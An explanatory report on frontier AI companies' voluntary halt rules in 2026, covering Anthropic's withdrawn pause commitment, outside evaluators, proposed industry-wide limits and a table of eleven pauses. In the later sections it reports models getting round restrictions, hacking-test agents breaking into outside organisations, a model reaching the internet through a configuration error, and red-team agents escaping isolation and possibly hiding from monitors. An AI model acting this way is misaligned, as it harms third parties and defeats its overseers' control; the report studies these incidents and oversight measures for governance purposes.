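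METR's team of six may be too small. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell's firm sells security services, so it gains if companies buy more scrutiny, but his point about team size is hard to dispute. The comparison also fails because bank examiners, unlike METR's team, work for regulators that can order a bank to stop what it is doing.

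The more serious worry is that AI companies will capture their evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, as Reuters reported in October. Anthropic pays one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work and already runs a joint business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a company should assess it. Before Goodfire became one of the four assessors, OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The Gujarat experiment showed how much auditors' reports can change when someone other than the audited company assigns the auditors, pays them and checks their work, and no AI company has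 accepted all three conditions.

An evaluator embedded in a company can lose its independence for reasons other than money. If it publishes a harsh report, the company may remove it and end the access it needs to do useful work. Its staff may also come to like the company employees they work beside. Fixed terms that the company cannot cut short would help with the first problem. Rotating the staff would help with the second, though each new person would need time to learn the systems.

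Outsiders may need years of experience with similar models to judge whether a new one is safe, but they need much less to check whether it has crossed a preset limit. If a company has promised to stop the run when a model completes 10 of 40 tasks, outsiders need only the test records, and perhaps a repeat of the test, to confirm that it completed 11. A company that doubts outsiders' judgement could ask them only whether the limit was crossed, and let its own experts debate the model's safety while the run is stopped.

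## Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and the dispute over it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. As far as the public knows, the promise had never stopped a training run. Anthropic argued that its competitors would not stop, and that it had proved hard to tell whether the triggers it wrote in 2023 had been met. Critics replied that a company cannot bind itself with a rule it is free to drop once the rule becomes burdensome.

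### The promise and its exceptions

The 2023 policy defined the safeguards for Anthropic's second and third safety levels in detail. It left the fourth level and above mostly blank because, as Anthropic explained when it announced the 2026 version, safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. The board could approve changes, and the only exception related to competitors was the "extreme emergency" described earlier.

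The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

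But the exception was in a footnote, and the policy's opening summary sounded unconditional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, the summary calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would have expected Anthropic to stop even if other developers did not.

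### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had also specified safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, and now does so only for the next one. The policy would have required protection against theft by state-backed hackers for Anthropic's most capable future models, but now recommends it for the whole industry instead. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

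Anthropic also raised the threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single threshold, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. At that point Anthropic commits only to pursuing its own published safety goals, though it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe.

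Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had also dropped its arrangements for keeping a pause feasible. A company that stops preparing for a pause makes pausing harder, and so becomes less likely to do it later.

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the danger from its models and explain its decisions to continue. The reports also cover models used only inside Anthropic, if it thinks they add significant risk. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors' models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

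Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had met one of the Roadmap's goals almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system for attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders who had tried to break them for rewards. In 24 comparisons with the best human entry, the system won 23 and tied one. Anthropic set and marked this test itself, and meeting the goal did not require it to give up a product or a training run, so the result is weak evidence on whether a public goal could hold back a launch.

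Anthropic still says it would accept stronger safeguards, and the delays they might bring, if its competitors adopted them too or if it had a clear lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. Anthropic would also have to judge its own lead, and a company that feels rivals close behind will tend to think its lead is small. Williams and Freund could not tell whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the few commitments it still makes unconditionally.

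Anthropic has kept amending the policy. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, according to the company's log of changes. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

### The case for withdrawing it

Anthropic argued first that its triggers had not worked as alarms. It had expected a model to cross a threshold clearly enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, by early 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials end.

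Anthropic had responded to this uncertainty cautiously in May 2025, switching on the third-level safeguards without proof that they were needed, which it could do at a reasonable cost. The higher levels were harder to meet because they seemed to require protection against the best-resourced governments. Anthropic cited a report from the research institute RAND that called the strictest such security "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

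Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the rewrite. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the security ready in that time without either pausing, possibly for years, or restricting use in ways that would slow the company about as much.

He also thought the old rule had distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company, everyone who reads the test results has a reason to find that it has not. A severe halt rule can therefore make people read the evidence more optimistically. A company could address this problem without removing the halt. Clinical trials have the same problem, and their sponsors let a committee with no stake in the treatment read the results.

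Karnofsky thinks a firm commitment is worth making only when those making it can be confident that keeping it will turn out to be right. He could not specify conditions under which pausing alone would always be wise, because that depends on the politics at the time and on who would find the evidence convincing. He did not rule out such a pause, and said he had a private list of circumstances that might call for one. The list can guide Anthropic's decision, but because it is private, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has ignored it.

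### Would stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument was about competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that stops loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. Anthropic also argued that pausing would harm safety, because less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful research on the newest models.

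Invented figures can show what this argument depends on. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a dangerous kind of system. The chance of disaster is 10% if the careful company is first and 20% if the careless one is, so the overall risk is 15%. If the careful company halted for six months to improve its safeguards, its own figure would fall to 4%, but the careless company would then have an 80% chance of being first. The overall risk would rise to 16.8%, so halting would be a mistake.

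Now suppose the careful company has overestimated its own safety and its figure is really 18%. The overall risk without a halt is then 19%. If the halt again cuts the company's own figure by three fifths, the overall risk falls to 17.4%, and the company should halt. The decision therefore depends on the company's belief that it is much safer than its rival, and companies are likely to be optimistic about that.

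The halt might also persuade the rival to stop and make the same improvements. In the first version of the example, that would make the race even again and cut both companies' risks by three fifths, bringing the overall risk to 6%. The careful company should then halt if it thinks the chance of persuading its rival is more than about one in six.

Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone now, it would persuade almost nobody. He expects that Anthropic would look deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that an offer to stop racing is most credible when it comes from the leader, and that this is a reason to stay ahead. Williams and Freund give more weight to what a pause would signal. They argue that a pause requiring sacrifice would show that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying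 a release would not get the same reaction.

### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Many critics were angrier about what Anthropic's staff had said between 2023 and 2025 than about the new policy. When someone complained online that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

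Mowshowitz collected these exchanges and concluded that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, some of them when deciding where to work. Hubinger answered that he had only said where the lines were, never that Anthropic could not move them. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more, writing that staff, including himself, had presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky seems to have been consistent. Even Habryka acknowledged that Karnofsky had always described the policies to him as something weaker than a binding promise.

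Habryka and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was right to drop a rule it was not going to follow. They object that it made the promise in the first place and that it still uses the word "commitment" for its new plans. Mowshowitz prefers "statements of intent". He also credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the rule, which he considers more honest than changing the text just before a release.

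Williams and Freund ended up closer to Anthropic's side. Their first reaction was negative, but they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they considered the loss smaller than it looked. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception for competitors, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more. They still complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and feared that other companies would copy the retreat without publishing the reports.

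A halt rule can still influence a company that is free to change it if changing it is costly. Suppose a company expects to lose $2 billion in trust, recruits and customers if it abandons its rule. It will follow the rule if the delay costs $1 billion and abandon it if the delay costs $10 billion. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It met the third-level requirements, which it could afford, and withdrew the requirements it expected to be ruinous. Karnofsky says that revising the policy took a year of hard work, so the policy was at least somewhat hard to change. But a voluntary rule is probably weakest for the most dangerous models, because they are likely to need the longest and most expensive halts.

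Chris Painter of METR worried that without a threshold that could halt development, danger might build up slowly, with no single moment that set off an alarm. He called this "frog-boiling". The old thresholds were hard to interpret, but they at least required Anthropic to check on a particular date whether it had crossed one.

### Optimism, competition or learning

Each explanation of the withdrawal predicts something different, though some predictions overlap.

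| What to look for | What it would support | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The company plays down the danger when it drops the rule | Optimism about AI | Anthropic still says the industry needs the stronger safeguards |
| It keeps affordable safeguards and drops those that would put it behind | Competition or self-interest | It did this |
| It slows down once rivals are bound too, or once it is well ahead | Competition | Neither condition has clearly held |
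| It replaces a bad trigger with a better one | Learning | It rewrote the thresholds but attached no halt to them |
| It planned the change before the rule was about to apply | Learning | Staff discussed it from January 2025, but leaders already expected to cross the thresholds soon |

Anthropic did learn something about its tests, and Karnofsky had predicted the revisions before he had to defend them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024), he compared such commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to find its faults.

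Competition explains why Anthropic removed the pause better than what it learned about its tests does, and Anthropic says much the same itself. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can treat it as though it has, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Anthropic could have done the same at the higher levels and accepted a halt. It declined because a halt would have been long and its competitors would have kept going.

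It is harder to tell whether Anthropic feared for safety or for its revenue, since either concern was a reason to continue. A company that cared only about safety should welcome a law that halted everyone, including itself. Anthropic now asks for something close to that, though critics note that a large company can also profit from rules that smaller ones struggle to meet.

The people who wrote the 2023 policy had already been too optimistic about governments and about how clearly tests would reveal danger. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". Their optimism led to a rule stricter than Anthropic was willing to obey, whereas the optimists in the earlier invented example wrote one that was too lax. In both cases the company would fail to stop when it should.

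The present policy may be optimistic too. Anthropic's case for continuing depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier. The section of its first Risk Report on the benefits of its being there was written by people with a strong interest in the conclusion. An outside body could test part of this belief by comparing Anthropic's safeguards and accidents with those of its rivals. If Anthropic's safeguards and accident record were no better and it continued anyway, competing for the sake of safety would no longer be a good explanation for its decision.

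### Limits that would bind every company

If competition is the obstacle to pausing, a halt rule has to cover the competitors. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's own reasoning obliged it to campaign harder for regulation, and it has since campaigned more. In June 2026 it argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough. Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law cover developers who use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

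Companies could also agree among themselves, but competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

That month, OpenAI asked the United States to lead a global standard for the next phase of AI, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a system can do, and for a voluntary initiative among the leading companies. To turn such a standard into a halt rule, someone would have to choose a measurement and a limit.

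### Pachocki's common ceiling

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a level of capability that none of them would pass until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen.

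OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. This is the average, over a text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, with the sign reversed. Lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on a sample of its own code. The right-hand column converts each result into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

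| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger. Developers can track it throughout training, so they can see a limit approaching, and they don't need to agree on which abilities are dangerous. Measuring METR's time horizon, by contrast, requires long tasks that people must first complete for comparison.

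But perplexity measures only pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart and the later model is far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from having models reason at length before answering. A ceiling set just past GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed almost all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and would combine perplexity with other measurements.

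Companies also cannot compare their scores directly, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 200 units. If the score is the error per token, a company that splits the passage into 250 tokens gets 0.80, while one that uses 200 longer tokens gets 1.00. If companies had to stop when their score fell below 0.90, only the first would have to stop. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but a company that trained on more computer code would still do better on a test made of code. An outside body would need to keep a varied set of secret texts and run the test itself.

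Choosing the limit would also be difficult. No model can predict everything, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that score, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. A limit that was only slightly too lenient could then let through a much more capable model. OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of when new abilities might appear, and Pachocki says he does not know what they would be.

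Pachocki suggested resuming once there is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A company waiting to resume should not be the one to decide whether that successor works well enough. Sam Altman supported the proposal, but no other developer had publicly agreed to it, and Pachocki named no first limit or date, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

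### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they developed more capable models. It would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, though the model may do safety work during that time.

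The waiting period limits how fast AI systems could improve one another. If AI eventually did everything else needed to build a new model almost instantly, and each model had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. At the present pace the wait would matter less, because people and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

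Unlike most halt rules, this one would start a pause with every new frontier model, whether or not anyone had found the model dangerous, so optimists could not avoid the pause by disputing a test. The pause would also end without anyone showing that the model was safe, unless the agency stepped in. People could still dispute what counts as exempt safety work, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful for building the next one.

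Critics disagree about whether Amodei wants too much or too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, thinks slowing down is not enough. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulator trustworthy. If the wait delayed two generations of models a year by 90 days each, American companies would lose about six months a year. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so that lead could disappear within one or two years unless China slowed down too. He wants to protect it by restricting exports of advanced chips while seeking an agreement with China.

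Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. The 2023 policy at least named tests. This promise depends entirely on Anthropic's leaders changing their minds, and they would be deciding under the pressures that a halt rule is supposed to guard against.

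Anthropic may yet write a more definite rule. In its October roadmap, it accepted that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to cover the speed of development, and it set a target of 15 January 2027 for publishing a framework, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). To restore what version 3.0 removed, the framework would have to state which findings stop a training run and who gives the order. The target is non-binding, and Anthropic can decide not to publish the framework as long as it explains why.

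## The pauses and delays of 2026

The public knows of at least eleven times in 2026 when OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta stopped or delayed work on AI models for safety reasons. Only one of these halts clearly began because a model seemed to have reached a threshold the company had written down beforehand. Four followed incidents in which models did things nobody had authorised, and most of the others began when a company judged its safeguards were not ready.

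In every case the company itself decided to stop.

| Halt | When | What prompted it | Trigger written beforehand | What stopped and what continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal use of one model | Disclosed 20 July | The model got round restrictions | None known | Internal use of that model stopped |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | Two weeks in summer | The Hugging Face attack | None known | Training of the newest models meant for release stopped; other research and products continued |
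| OpenAI, work on Astra | From 7 August | Test results on hacking | Yes, the Critical threshold | Work below new security requirements stopped; the rest continued |
| OpenAI, its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The attack and Astra's test results | In part | The run stopped; smaller runs continued |
| OpenAI, its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet | None known | Training, evaluation and internal use stopped |
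| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | None known | Release stopped |
| Anthropic, tests and training | Several weeks in summer | Break-ins during hacking tests | None known | Outside hacking tests and riskier training stopped |
| Anthropic, release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Weak filters against misuse | A standard, but not a public one | General release stopped |
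| Anthropic, internal use of one model | Announced 30 November | Unfinished tests and controls | None known | Full internal use stopped; limited use continued |
| Anthropic, its next model | November to January at least | No incident | None known | The initial stage of training did not start |
| Meta, a Muse model | Disclosed in September | Safety and security concerns | None known | Launch stopped |

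### OpenAI's summer halts

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods. To finish a task, the model had bypassed restrictions on contacting an outside service, whereas earlier models had given up. Most controls on AI assistants check one action at a time, and OpenAI concluded that this was no longer enough for models that work for hours or days.

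The same day, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training, because AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI later explained that in this incident, the attack on Hugging Face, models taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards had strayed from their tasks and entered other organisations' systems.

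According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company next stopped running its most advanced models in research that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of executing code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

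OpenAI has since said that the summer pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop work that poses an unacceptable safety risk, which would mean the pause followed a preset rule. The table does not count this commitment as a trigger because it applies only when OpenAI itself finds the risk unacceptable. Any voluntary pause would therefore count as keeping the commitment, and outsiders could hardly ever show that the company had broken it.

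OpenAI wrote a much more definite halt rule that summer. Its monitoring system now raises a top-priority alert when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The staff on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June, OpenAI's responders had seen no need to stop the test that led to the attack. Under the new rule, testing should pause if staff admit they could not explain an alert in half an hour, even if nobody believes the model is dangerous. Tired or optimistic staff might still call an alert false too readily. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

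### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had run the tests over the previous few days, reached its conclusion the night before, and paused any Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework.

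OpenAI read the evidence cautiously, at least at this stage. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. In the invented example of a training run, an engineer used the same worry to argue that a score of 11 was really a 9. OpenAI instead built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Experts also found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI reported these results and named Astra its first Critical model.

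The threshold may not fully explain this caution. The Hugging Face attack came less than a month before the August announcement, and the company, having just lost control of some agents, might have been careful with Astra whatever its framework required.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt development at that level, so this is the closest thing yet to a public test of a written halt rule. The table compares the wording of the framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, with what the company reported. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

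| What the framework required | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| The trigger is that a model can, without human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity against many well-protected critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Could not rule this out on 7 August; judged that Astra met the threshold by 1 September |
| OpenAI must "halt further development" | Paused some Astra work and continued the rest; restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August |
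| The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard" | Was applying stricter security requirements by 7 August; published two general aims for Critical safeguards on 1 September |
| During development, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize associated risks" | Isolated the model, monitored its use of tools and strengthened its alignment training |
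| Before release, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Believed that Astra's safeguards did so |

There is a reasonable case that OpenAI kept its rule. The halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate standards, and OpenAI already had stricter security requirements on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical. Only work that met them could continue. By September the company had also strengthened its protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model, and it limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model whose safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had been preparing for nearly four weeks, which may explain why two days could have been enough.

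One can also reasonably argue that OpenAI never did what the rule required. The framework calls for a halt to development, but the company stopped only the parts that fell short of its security requirements. On 18 August it was still putting those requirements in place. Many Astra workloads remained on hold that day (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026), but others were running. The standard had to cover safeguards as well as security, and OpenAI published its aims for Critical safeguards only after it had restarted the large run.

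OpenAI did not mention its promise to halt in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. In the 1 September announcement, it relied on the framework's separate test for release, writing that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

The right reading depends largely on when OpenAI finished its standard for Critical models. If it had a complete standard on 7 August, its conduct fits the wording. If it finished later, Astra training in the interim is hard to reconcile with the rule. A defender could argue that the halt applied only once OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical, but that reading would let the company postpone a halt by taking longer over its assessment. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the standard, with its date, and a list of the Astra training that ran in August.

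The reading that favours OpenAI makes the rule look weak. If requirements that a company is still introducing count as a specified standard, a halt can end on the day it begins, and the promise to halt adds very little to the ordinary duty to use safeguards.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI's public case for release relied mainly on its own tests. In one set of prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set, based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

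These are large improvements, but the framework requires OpenAI to choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold it must reach. The announcement of 1 September gave no figure below which OpenAI would have refused to release Astra.

Without a pass mark, 91.5% is hard to interpret. An attacker with ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals, so the true risk could be much lower. The perfect result on the second test is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's announcement did not say how many times the test was run. Even if OpenAI ran it 100 times and saw no attempts, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%.

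OpenAI did not say in these announcements who had approved the release. Its framework leaves that decision to the chief executive or his designate. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported that on 7 August, with the assessment unfinished, Altman wrote that the company was working to make Astra generally available and needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long". He might have delayed the release if the later tests had gone badly, but he had already told the public what result he hoped for.

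According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, described a stricter attitude to training. She said that however long it took to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". A halt that lasts until requirements are met resists pressure better than one with a target end date, provided that someone other than the waiting team decides when the work is good enough.

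### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's summer repairs did not prevent another incident. In August the company said it had designed its network controls so that a single compromised workload or service could not give access to the internet. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. It then stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models.

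NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. But OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The pause therefore began on 20 September.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. Some agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws the agents had found and restarted. It said it had not found a way out "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out escape routes that were difficult to use or visible to the monitors.

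In November OpenAI made this kind of incident a preset trigger for stopping work. Its models now train without access to the live internet, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When staff order a stop, the system cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

Automatic sales worked better than reminders for the investors in the laboratory market, which is some reason to expect an automatic halt to work better than an alert. The new trigger is also easier to interpret than a capability threshold. People can argue for weeks about whether a model is superhuman at research, but usually not about whether it has connected to the internet. The halt still depends on the monitors detecting the connection and on nobody weakening them.

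OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. On 28 September it halted the planned release after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of what it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. By then it had held the model for more than seven weeks, far longer than it had paused training in September. Making a model reliably stay within its instructions may take much longer than patching a faulty network, which a company can do in days.

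### Anthropic and Meta

Incidents also prompted Anthropic's summer halts. In July it reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. At the end of August it announced that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Meta disclosed a similar break-in by a Muse model on 5 August. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he may also have meant problems besides the break-in.

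On 30 November Amodei announced further restrictions, which news reports sometimes confused. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press article on WPXI's website, describes them as a delay to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Amodei's words support the second account, since he discussed the release hold separately and gave it no end date.

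The release hold comes closer to a halt rule. Anthropic found that its classifiers, which detect attempts to misuse a model, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It will hold those models until the classifiers improve. In principle, someone could test whether the classifiers had reached that standard, but Anthropic has not published it. The hold does not cover everything. Scripps News pointed out in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the months before the announcement, including updates to its top models. Amodei also said that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

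Amodei said the purpose of the training delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". No test result or incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff onto safety and security work and to set up computers that better protect its models from theft. The timing was good because pretraining had not begun. Nobody had a half-finished model to defend, so the pressures behind escalation of commitment should have been weaker than they would be three weeks before the end of a run.

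The delay is a real setback for Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress equals about twelve weeks at the earlier pace, although delaying one stage of training does not stop all progress. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but other news may have moved the price, and investors might have reacted worse to a delay of a year.

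Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January. He named no measurement, and the people who must be satisfied are the ones waiting to train the model. Under this wording, Anthropic will start training in January unless its leaders object.

A stricter condition would keep training on hold until something specific happened. For example, Anthropic could require an outside team to spend two weeks trying to steal a dummy file from the new computers, and start training only if the team failed. METR's staff inside the company could then report whether Anthropic had complied.

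### What set off the halts

Four of the eleven halts followed incidents, one followed a preset threshold, one followed both, and five followed test results or general caution without any published limit. The count excludes Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on later models, because that rule applies to every new frontier model.

The totals depend on whether related halts are counted separately. If OpenAI's training pause, its Astra restrictions and the hold on its large run count as one halt, there are nine in total. Three of those followed incidents alone, and one followed both an incident and a threshold. Preset thresholds played a part in very few halts under either count.

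The thresholds partly explain this. The Preparedness Framework bases halts on what a model can do, but several of the year's worst surprises were things models had already done, such as entering another company's systems. OpenAI had no published rule requiring it to stop training if that happened. It could have written one in 2025 without knowing how the next model would behave.

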